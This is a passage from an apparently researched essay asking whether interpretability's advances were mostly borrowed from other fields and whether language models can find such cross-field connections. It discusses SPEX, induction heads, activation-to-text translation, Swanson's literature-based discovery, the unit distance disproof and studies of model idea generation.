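| "good" and "not" | −0.875 |

When both words are kept, the single-word terms change sign, and the output is −0.125 + 0.125 − 1.125 − 0.875 = −2. The Shapley values, 0.25 and −2.25, are −2 times the single-word coefficients. The coefficient for the pair cancels out of both values, so they could not reveal the interaction.

SPEX relies on sparsity, as compressed sensing does. Of all the possible coefficients, only a few are large, and most of those involve fewer than five inputs. The algorithm finds them in four steps:

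1. Run the model on a structured family of masked texts, chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and the results give the total of each group. Since large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. Repeat this with selected words switched between hidden and kept. Each switch reverses a coefficient's sign if it affects an odd number of the words in that coefficient's set. The pattern of signs is therefore a binary message that identifies the set.
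3. Decode the message. The switches follow a BCH code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data, and a standard algorithm from 1969 recovers the set.
4. Remove the coefficients found so far, which may leave a single large one in other groups, and try again.

Ten signs are enough to identify one word among 1,000, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and about 50 are enough to identify a set of up to five words. SPEX uses three groupings, so it needs roughly 3 × 256 × 50, or 38,000, model runs.

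Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets by checking how well its coefficients predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings. On long texts, its predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that give each part of the text a single number. In one case, the answer to a question depended on three sentences out of 128, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important group of three.

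In another test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

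SPEX builds on a 2014 algorithm that needed a good deal of adaptation. The algorithm failed on every problem in the paper until Kang and colleagues modified it. An earlier attempt by some of the same researchers used a different transform, which amplified small measurement errors. Kannan Ramchandran, an electrical engineer, connected the fields as an author of both the 2014 algorithm and SPEX.

SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and a person still has to interpret the groups it finds. It also has the problem of absence, because its coefficients describe how the model responds to texts full of neutral markers. For many uses, 38,000 runs are too many to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same authors, was designed to need fewer.

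## Were the breakthroughs mostly recombination?

Sparse coding, brain decoding, causal mediation and the Shapley value all existed for years before interpretability researchers used anything like them. This history suggests an argument about the future:

1. Interpretability's breakthroughs mostly recombine existing literature.
2. Language models that have read widely are good at finding such recombinations.
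3. Finding them is the slow step.

Therefore, such breakthroughs should arrive early.

"Early" could mean two things. Models might propose good combinations of ideas before they gain other research abilities, such as running a long series of experiments without help. Or breakthroughs might arrive before dangerous AI, meaning any AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it has the wrong goals. People who hope that interpretability will make AI safe need the second, and the first doesn't guarantee it. If models learn to combine ideas a year before they learn to test them, but become dangerous within a month of learning to combine them, researchers won't have turned many of those ideas into working tools by then.

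The first premise, that the breakthroughs were mostly recombination, matters most because a talent for recombining would not otherwise produce more of them. Lee Sharkey defends something close to it in the 2025 essay *mech interp is not pre paradigmatic*, arguing that mechanistic interpretability inherits almost every concept, method and standard of evidence from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks.

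A commenter with a neuroscience background replied that some of these parallels are shallow. The commenter argued that turning something up or down and watching what happens is the most basic experiment in any science, so researchers would surely have ablated parts of networks even if neuroscience had never existed. The commenter also pointed out that the older ideas on Sharkey's list date from decades when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped. Some ideas that look borrowed from a distant field may therefore come from the fields that interpretability grew out of.

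### The imports compared

Some of the dates below are debatable, because a method can reach a field several times before anyone notices.

| Import | Source | Use in interpretability | Delay (years) | What had to be added | Who carried it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 1901 | 1991 | 90 | Almost nothing | Elman |
| Shapley value | 1953 | 2004 | 51 | A rule for absent inputs, faster estimates | Keinan and colleagues, later Štrumbelj and Kononenko |
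| Aumann–Shapley method | 1968 | 2017 | 49 | A choice of baseline | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Minimum description length | 1978 | 2020 | 42 | A way to score probes with it | Voita and Titov |
| Matching pursuit | 1993 | 2025 | 32 | Training the dictionary through the algorithm's steps | Costa and colleagues |
| Sparse coding | 1996 | 2021 | 25 | A fast encoder, automatic labels, causal tests | Yun and colleagues, then several groups |
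| Causal mediation | 2001 | 2020 | 19 | A choice of mediators and of output measure | Vig and colleagues |
| Brain decoding | 2005 | 2016 | 11 | Control tasks | Probably nobody (independent invention) |
| Representational similarity | 2008 | 2019 | 11 | An index that matches layers across networks | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Sparse Fourier algorithm | 2014 | 2025 | 11 | Changes without which it failed | Kang and colleagues |
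| Causal abstraction | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 1–3 | A learned rotation | Geiger's group |

The median delay is 25 years. Ablation is missing because lesion studies have no single source that could start the clock.

Most of the people in the last column already worked on neural networks or language and found the method in another field. The clearest exception is Kannan Ramchandran, who came from signal processing and brought the sparse Fourier algorithm along.

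### What the delay was waiting for

A field can be late to borrow an idea because nobody has thought of borrowing it, computers are too slow, or there is nothing yet to use it on. Most of these methods came late because there was not yet a model worth explaining.

Mueller and colleagues describe what researchers did before such models existed. In the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, researchers also inspected every weight and activation of a small network and worked out the rule each neuron had learned. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Through the 1990s, networks were often small enough to read directly, or could be pruned until they were, so researchers had little use for causal interventions. Research groups also tended to build their own model for each study rather than share one.

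This changed after 2012, when researchers began to share large pretrained networks that performed well for reasons nobody understood. AlexNet, an image network, came out that year, and widely used word vectors followed in 2013. BERT and GPT-2 followed around 2019. If we start the clock when a suitable model appeared, the delays shrink:

- Causal mediation reached GPT-2 in about one year instead of 19.
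- Sparse coding reached word vectors in two years instead of 19.
- The Aumann–Shapley method reached deep image networks in five years instead of 49.
- Representational similarity took seven years instead of 11.

The Shapley value is harder to explain this way. Statisticians were interpreting linear regressions long before it was published in 1953, but Richard Lindeman and colleagues didn't propose an equivalent way to divide a regression's accuracy among its inputs until 1980. With ten inputs, the exact calculation needs 1,024 regressions. That was a lot of work in the 1950s but much less by the 1970s, so for at least part of the delay, statisticians probably lacked the idea rather than the computing power.

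Sparse coding is the best candidate for a connection that interpretability researchers missed. By Sharkey's account, researchers had found polysemantic neurons in deep networks by 2016, and neuroscientists had been observing cells with "mixed selectivity" since perhaps 1998. Gabriel Goh suggested in 2016 that networks might represent more features than they have neurons. Dictionary learning was a well-known method for that kind of problem, but nobody applied it to a transformer until 2021. Image networks were available to test it on throughout those five years, which is a long time in this field.

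But having the idea was not enough. In May 2023, Anthropic's team wrote on its Transformer Circuits Thread that informal experiments had convinced them superposition would not be easy to solve. They had already chosen dictionary learning and were building the infrastructure to test it on a large scale. Computing power also mattered. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that training sparse autoencoders on larger models can be computationally intensive, and their case study used a transformer with only four layers.

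Sharkey said that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount. That seems about right for the ideas in this table. Someone who knew all the relevant literature in 2016 might have brought sparse autoencoders to interpretability a few years earlier. But causal mediation, which dates from 2001, couldn't have been applied to GPT-2 until the model existed.

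### Combining, exploring and transforming

People build new ideas from concepts they already have, so we can call almost any idea a recombination in hindsight. If the word covers every idea, the first premise is true but doesn't help us predict what language models will find.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which helps to narrow the question. As *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) summarises them, combinatorial creativity joins existing concepts in a new way, exploratory creativity searches within a given conceptual space, and transformational creativity changes the space itself. The distinction matters here because Shahhosseini and colleagues find that current methods for generating ideas with language models are mostly combinatorial or exploratory.

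Applying Pearl's mediation formulas to attention heads is combination. The successive thresholds researchers tried in sparse autoencoders are exploration, because each varies a known design. Transformation is harder to identify. The move from neurons to directions as the basic unit transformed interpretability by changing what researchers looked for. But the idea was already ordinary in connectionism, and Sharkey traces it to work from around 1990.

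Parameter decomposition, Sharkey's own candidate for the next big change, shows how hard it can be to say whether an idea is new. It splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Sharkey suggests that this replaces features with mechanisms as the fundamental unit of a network, but stresses that these are early ideas. A commenter replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's text and argued that the result described what the field was already doing. The approach also chooses between explanations by minimum description length, an idea borrowed from outside interpretability.

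A more useful test is how much work remains once someone names the parts to combine. Suppose a competent researcher in 2019 had been given GPT-2 and Pearl's 2001 paper and told to combine them. The researcher would still have had to choose the mediators and an output measure, but would probably have arrived at something like the experiment by Vig and colleagues. The same instruction would have worked for principal component analysis, the Aumann–Shapley method, description length and representational similarity.

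Recombination alone would not have been enough for causal abstraction, where no group of neurons matched the algorithm until Geiger and colleagues learned a rotation. The sparse Fourier algorithm failed on every problem until Kang and colleagues modified it. Sparse autoencoders fall in between, because the pieces, including the fast encoder, already existed, but someone had to make them work together on language models. By this test, roughly half of the imports in the table are recombinations in a strong enough sense to support the argument, while the rest also needed further invention.

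### Induction heads

A table of borrowed methods can't show what share of breakthroughs were borrowed, because it leaves out ideas that originated within the field. One of the best-known of these is the induction head, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found by taking apart very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Take "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", treating each word as one token:

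1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next one. The activation at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a position that recorded "cat" as the previous token. It finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen. It needs at least two layers, because the later head attends to information that an earlier head wrote. A head in a one-layer model can only learn fixed associations, such as C being more likely after B if A appeared earlier.

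Elhage and colleagues made the search manageable by studying models with no feedforward blocks and at most two layers. They then rewrote each model as a sum of paths. If every layer has one head and we hold the attention weights fixed, two layers multiply out to

(1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁

Here h₁ and h₂ are what the two heads do to the activations, and the 1 in each bracket represents the activations passing through unchanged. Each of the four terms is one route through the model. Similarly expanding the scores that determine where a head attends showed how the later head uses the earlier one.

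This algebra is ordinary, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their conceptual points were new. They discovered what the trained heads were doing, which nobody could have learned by reading because no pair of earlier papers contained it.

The case for calling it a recombination is weak. Compression programs have exploited repeated strings since the 1970s by pointing back to the earlier copy. But knowing this would at most have suggested a hypothesis, which a researcher would still have had to test by looking inside a model.

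Borrowed methods became more important in the follow-up. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They analysed 34 transformers throughout training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too.

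Olsson and colleagues compared their approach to that of a neuroscientist who studies brain development and injuries. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small models without feedforward blocks, but they had only correlations for large models.

The same distinction applies to other work on networks. Researchers found that a transformer had learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms, and that late layers partly compensate for a missing attention head. They may have used tools from other fields, but these facts about particular models were not in any literature. The first premise, that the breakthroughs were mostly recombination, is much more plausible for interpretability's methods than for its discoveries.

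### Translating activations into text

The other counterexample is a method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both are trained to minimise

loss = ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

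The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even true. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal text. After the initial training, the two copies explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raises this to 60% to 80%.

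The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The descriptions can also be wrong in detail, for example by naming a king who does not appear in the text. To test causal influence, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The steering changed a planned rhyme about half the time.

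This method recombines mostly recent ideas, and most of them come from interpretability itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes two of the method's predecessors, both from 2024. Patchscopes puts an activation into an unmodified model's prompt and asks the model to explain it, while LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* extended that training to many more kinds of question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the reconstructor, which removed the need for labelled answers. The autoencoder is older, but interpretability researchers were already using it every day.

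Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar design at about the same time, which suggests the combination was fairly easy to see once its parts existed. One part was a language model good enough to write and understand the descriptions, so even a perfect reader of the literature in 2015 could not have made the method work.

According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is now among the more promising approaches. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in its December 2026 update that its old goal of fully explaining networks by decomposing them into interpretable components has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable and already underlies monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This shift counts against the first premise if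 "existing literature" means distant fields, because the agenda that relied on borrowed dictionary methods has lost priority to one whose closest predecessors were two years old.

### Imports that fail

Histories of borrowing also leave out the methods from other fields that researchers tried on neural networks and abandoned, so we can't use these histories to estimate how often borrowing works. A machine that proposed combinations would be extremely valuable if half of all attempts produced something useful, but if only one in a thousand did, most of the value would lie in knowing which combinations to try.

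In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition, a famous borrowed idea, was the wrong explanation for the networks that made it popular. Cammarata had helped find the original example in InceptionV1, an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered the car from that combination. Cammarata also attributes the network's confusing last layer to design problems. After ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

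The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, Anthropic rated the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

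If this is right, sparse autoencoders solved a much smaller problem than researchers believed. But the essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give the hypothesis partial support. They found that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if neurons are readable, a dictionary would still have uses, because the residual stream, which the layers add to, has no privileged axes of its own.

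The dispute matters because sparse coding is the main example used to support the recombination argument. A language model trained on the relevant literature might have proposed sparse autoencoders in 2016, five years early, but we still can't say with confidence whether that would have advanced the field by five years or sent it on a detour sooner.

### Recombination across science

Studies of the whole scientific literature avoid part of this problem, because they count the papers that had little influence as well as those that succeeded. Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). For every pair of journals that appeared together in a reference list, they compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

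z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A high z means a conventional pair, and a negative z means that researchers cite the two journals together less often than chance would predict. The median z of a paper's pairs measured how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th percentile measured how unusual its most unusual combinations were. The outcome was whether the paper became a "hit", one of the 5% most cited.

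| Overall mix of references | Most unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Unusual | 9.1 |
| Conventional | Ordinary | 5.8 |
| Less conventional | Unusual | 5.3 |
| Less conventional | Ordinary | 2.1 |

Papers that were mostly conventional but included a few unusual combinations of sources had the highest hit rate, nearly twice the average. The better imports in interpretability fit this pattern, such as a paper about GPT-2 that cites mostly language research plus Pearl. But 91 of every 100 papers in this group were not hits, and papers with unusual combinations in a less conventional mix did only slightly better than average.

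Uzzi and colleagues measured reference lists, which may not reflect where the central idea came from. Feng Shi and James Evans looked at content as well in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines* (2023). They used tens of millions of papers and patents from the life sciences, physics and technology. Their model learned which keywords, and which cited journals, tended to appear together, and used these patterns to predict combinations in later work. They counted a paper as surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10% most cited.

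Neither study shows that most breakthroughs are recombinations. Both measure how often unusual combinations succeed, but the first premise is about how many successes are unusual combinations. Citations are also a rough measure of a breakthrough, since a popular paper can receive thousands of them and still be wrong.

Shi and Evans also found that surprising combinations came most often from researchers in one field who published a solution to a problem for an audience in a distant field, more than from individuals or teams with mixed backgrounds. Ramchandran's move from signal processing to language models fits that pattern. In most of interpretability's borrowing, though, people who already had a network to explain went looking for a method in another field.

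## Can language models find connections between distant fields?

The argument's second premise is that language models that have read widely are good at finding recombinations. To find one, a researcher has to notice that two bodies of work are relevant to each other, and then work out what follows from combining them. Information scientists were studying the first step long before language models existed.

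### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson published a hypothesis, based entirely on reading, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose blood vessels constrict in the cold. He combined findings from two groups of papers. One group reported that fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous, and the other suggested that similar changes might help Raynaud's patients.

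Swanson's argument rested on 25 published articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's. No citations linked the two groups, and nobody had stated the conclusion that followed from combining them. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". The general form of the argument is that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C.

Swanson later reported in a letter to a journal that doctors at Albany Medical College had tried fish oil on Raynaud's patients and concluded that it might improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes their trial, in which 32 patients were randomly given either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting which. A trial this small is weak evidence about the treatment, but it shows that reading alone had produced a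 hypothesis worth testing.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this kind of discovery suits machines because it requires more reading than any person can do. It also warns that most of the possible paths between concepts are scientifically meaningless. Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C, because the two effects can occur in different patients or the first can be too weak to produce the second. Only an experiment can settle whether A affects C.

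### Why had models found nothing?

Language models have read far more than Swanson did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and spot a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quoted this in February 2025 and said he had received no good answers. The Marginal Revolution blogger had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure by 2025.

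The essayist Gwern develops a version of that joke in *LLM Daydreaming*. People's minds keep working in the background and sometimes produce an insight about something they weren't thinking about. A language model runs only when someone gives it a task, and nobody asks about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome without already suspecting a link. Gwern proposes a "daydreaming loop" to fill the gap:

1. Pick two concepts at random from a large store.
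2. Have one model look for a non-obvious connection between them.
3. Have a second model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to invent. It would also be expensive, because almost all pairs yield nothing useful. Gwern roughly estimates that it would cost at most 20 times as much as ordinary use, and few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. Gwern suggests a second reason for the lack of discoveries: a model's weights are frozen after training, so it cannot learn from its own reasoning, much like a person who can form no new memories.

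The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, explains why there should be many connections to find between distant fields. Someone who knows N fields can look for connections in N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 fields give 45 pairs and 100 fields give 4,950. Hanson argues that academics neglect these intersections, partly because people in one field know only the public version of another and reject the version its experts use. Conference organisers who want to connect two fields also tend to invite the most prestigious people from each, and rarely the less prestigious specialists in the overlap. Hanson suggests having models look for conflicting beliefs between pairs of distant fields and replace them with more consistent ones, though models may not yet reason well enough to do this.

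A model could quickly work through all 4,950 pairs of 100 fields, but pairing two fields doesn't identify an idea to borrow. For example, the pair "neuroscience and machine learning" doesn't suggest sparse coding. If each field contains 1,000 ideas, there are about 5 billion pairs of ideas. A model that picked among them at random would spend nearly all its effort on useless pairs, so it also needs some way to judge which ones are promising.

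### The unit distance problem

The strongest evidence that models can have that sense came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose reasoning models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory. OpenAI had been testing the model on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and every pair involves two points.

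A grid can have more pairs of points at a longer distance. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if their coordinates differ by 1 and 8, or by 4 and 7, since 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. If we count every direction and ignore the edges, each point has 16 partners at that distance and 32 at a distance of √1,105. We can shrink the whole grid until the chosen distance equals 1.

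The number of partners depends on prime factors. If we write a grid point as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, we get a number system called the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes can be factored further in this system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). For each such prime, there are two factors to choose from, and each choice doubles the number of partners. Factoring 65 as 5 × 13 gives two choices, and factoring 1,105 as 5 × 13 × 17 gives three.

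Using more primes makes the distance longer, however, and the grid has to grow with it. The best result of this trade-off is

n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so that the number of pairs eventually falls below n^1.01, n^1.001 and every other fixed power above 1. The best proven upper limit was roughly n^(4/3), from 1984.

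The model proved that for infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof and comment on it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős had used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems. A well-chosen ordinary prime splits into more factors as these systems grow, so a few primes offer many choices. The resulting points lie in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects them onto the plane.

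A short calculation shows why this produces a fixed power. Let f be the size of the number system. Suppose each point has on average at least aᶠ partners, and there are at most bᶠ points. Then

partners per point ≥ (number of points)^(log a / log b)

With invented values of a = 2 and b = 1,000, the exponent is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 however large f becomes.

In larger number systems, elements are normally spaced further apart and unique factorisation fails more badly, which could cancel this gain. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to construct infinite towers of number systems, each contained in the next, in which both problems stay manageable. These towers were well known, and since the 1980s other researchers had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

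### What mathematicians had missed

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks the counterexample stayed hidden because a good mathematician had to meet four conditions at once:

1. Spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it.
3. Believe that it was worth extending Erdős's grid to other number systems.
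4. Know enough class field theory, the relevant part of number theory, to see that existing results would finish the job.

The third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed number system of the natural kind gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried a few systems would have seen no sign that the choice mattered, because the bound improves only if the systems grow without limit.

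Jacob Tsimerman came close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using families of number systems, but he kept their size bounded. He had thought of letting the size grow but found it "very scary", because such attempts take a long time to think through and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage here because they can work through difficult ideas for longer without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, going through many ideas quickly and becoming methodical when it reached the crucial one.

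Wide reading was therefore only part of the model's advantage. It helped most with the fourth condition, while the first two depended on time and willingness to try something unpopular. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they did studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. A model can stand in for a team that nobody would think to form, which is a more specific ability than noticing connections in general.

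Patel wondered why models don't notice things for themselves. In this case the model found the connection while working on a question OpenAI had given it, so the result fits Gwern's explanation better than it answers Patel's question.

We also can't infer a success rate from it. Wood points out that the announcement doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Daniel Litt says the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from running models on lists of problems, some of which they solved.

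It is unclear whether the model borrowed the ideas or reinvented them. Wood notes that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. If a human had written it, mathematicians would assume that the author had not known that work. They can't assume this of a model, because the work was probably in its training data. Historians of science use missing citations as evidence of independent discovery, but they may not be able to do this for discoveries by AI.

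### Difficulty as the length of a hint

Timothy Gowers, another of the commentators, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest sufficient hint, and t the time the expert needs to finish the proof after receiving it. An expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints of that length, so the difficulty is something like

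2ᵏ + t

To measure k, Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most commonly useful ones have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try a sequence of ever larger number systems, but keep the primes small.

The first hint takes only one bit if the alternative is "look for a proof". Gowers would count it as more, because it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Sawin, who suggested the third hint, thought an expert might still need more help. Gowers still guesses that the hints are fairly short in total, since an idea already in the literature needs only the hint "look it up". He thinks a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, on how few different distances n points can have, would need much longer hints because several of its ideas had no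 obvious connection to the problem.

Gowers called this wild speculation. If it is right, models have an advantage on problems whose hints are short, because they know a great deal and lose little by trying things that probably won't work. He did not expect them to be limited to such problems for long.

Gowers does not discuss interpretability, but we can try the measure on sparse autoencoders. Imagine an expert in 2016 who knows that many neurons in image networks are polysemantic. These invented hints might have been enough:

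1. Look for directions instead of neurons.
2. Assume that there are more features than neurons and that few are active at once.
3. Look up how other fields solve that problem.
4. If the standard method is too slow, train a network to do it in one pass.

If each hint is one of 32 equally likely suggestions, it carries 5 bits, so the four hints together carry 20 bits and have about a million possible sequences. A model could easily list them all, but testing them would be harder. A mathematician can reject a wrong proof by reading it, while an interpretability researcher usually has to train something and measure it. Sparse autoencoders needed large-scale infrastructure as well as the right idea, so by Gowers's measure much of the difficulty lay in testing.

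### Given the right two papers

Controlled tests can show how often models combine ideas successfully, which a single famous success cannot. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested only the second of the two abilities, working out what follows from a combination. They collected about 17,000 papers and had a language model identify two "parents" for each, meaning earlier papers whose ideas the later paper combined. The model under test read summaries of the parents and had to predict the later paper's main insight. Another model then rated how similar the prediction was to the real insight, from 1 to 10.

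| Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate real insights | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5.97 |

Google's much larger models did no better than Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. A score of 5 or 6 on this scale means the prediction partly overlaps with the real insight but misses at least one core mechanism.

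Targeted training helped more than size did. He-Yueya and colleagues rewarded the small model for predictions that resembled the real insights, using 10,335 examples from research on language. The model then improved in every field they tested, including quantitative biology and robotics. Excluding ties, two human judges preferred its predictions to the untrained version's in about 90% of comparisons, though they saw only 30 pairs.

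Two papers can usually be combined in several worthwhile ways, but the test is strict and counts only the published one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of combination researchers tend to publish. The test is also made easier by supplying the parent papers. Like the imagined researcher who was handed GPT-2 and Pearl's paper, the model doesn't have to work out which papers to combine, which is the step that Swanson found interesting.

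### Recall and invention

To test whether a model could find an idea that nobody had already written down, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to make models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They rewarded each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the chosen algorithm. They then gave it programming problems that required a solution as efficient as that algorithm. The models could run code, and after a failed attempt they received feedback from a copy of themselves. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

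| Help | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: successful attempts | Algorithms recovered | Gemma-4-12B: successful attempts | Algorithms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 10 of 20 | 35.2% | 11 of 20 |
| General hint | 38.8% | 13 of 20 | 40.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 20 of 20 | 73.2% | 20 of 20 |

A third model, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse. There were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints. With a general hint, at least one model recovered five of those nine. The other four, including Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, required step-by-step instructions. More feedback raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking but did not help it recover any additional algorithms.

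These models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of the largest models. The forgetting procedure can also damage other abilities. When it was used to make Gemma forget the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on that competition barely fell, and it still failed to recover the algorithm, so this damage can't explain every failure. In any case, inventing an algorithm is harder than connecting two existing ideas.

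In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used four models that had forgotten nothing, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. The models' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. They could still solve nearly every problem at least once, so they had the knowledge, but the name had helped them use it. Different fields often have different names for the same method. If recall depends this much on names, a model working in one field's vocabulary may fail to recall a method it knows from another.

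In *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026) address this with a system that breaks a research problem into questions and restates each one without jargon. For example, "How should a system decide when to take initiative vs. defer to human" becomes "When should control be exercised versus withheld?" The system then searches distant fields for answers and translates them back. This raised the average ratings of research proposals by 21% for novelty and 16% for insightfulness, but nobody carried the proposals out. Earlier studies had found that models already draw on other disciplines more readily than people do, often in superficial ways, so guidance on how to search may help more than encouragement to search more distant fields.

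### Ideas that cluster

Models asked for something new also tend to give similar answers. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas. They gave the list to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each for a novel but feasible combination of three ideas. They repeated the request 300 times and calculated how many distinct combinations the answers amounted to, from 1 if all the answers were identical to 300 if no two shared an idea.

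| Source of the 300 combinations | Separate requests | All in one request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 56.5 | 197.9 |
| Gemini | 97.4 | 182.7 |
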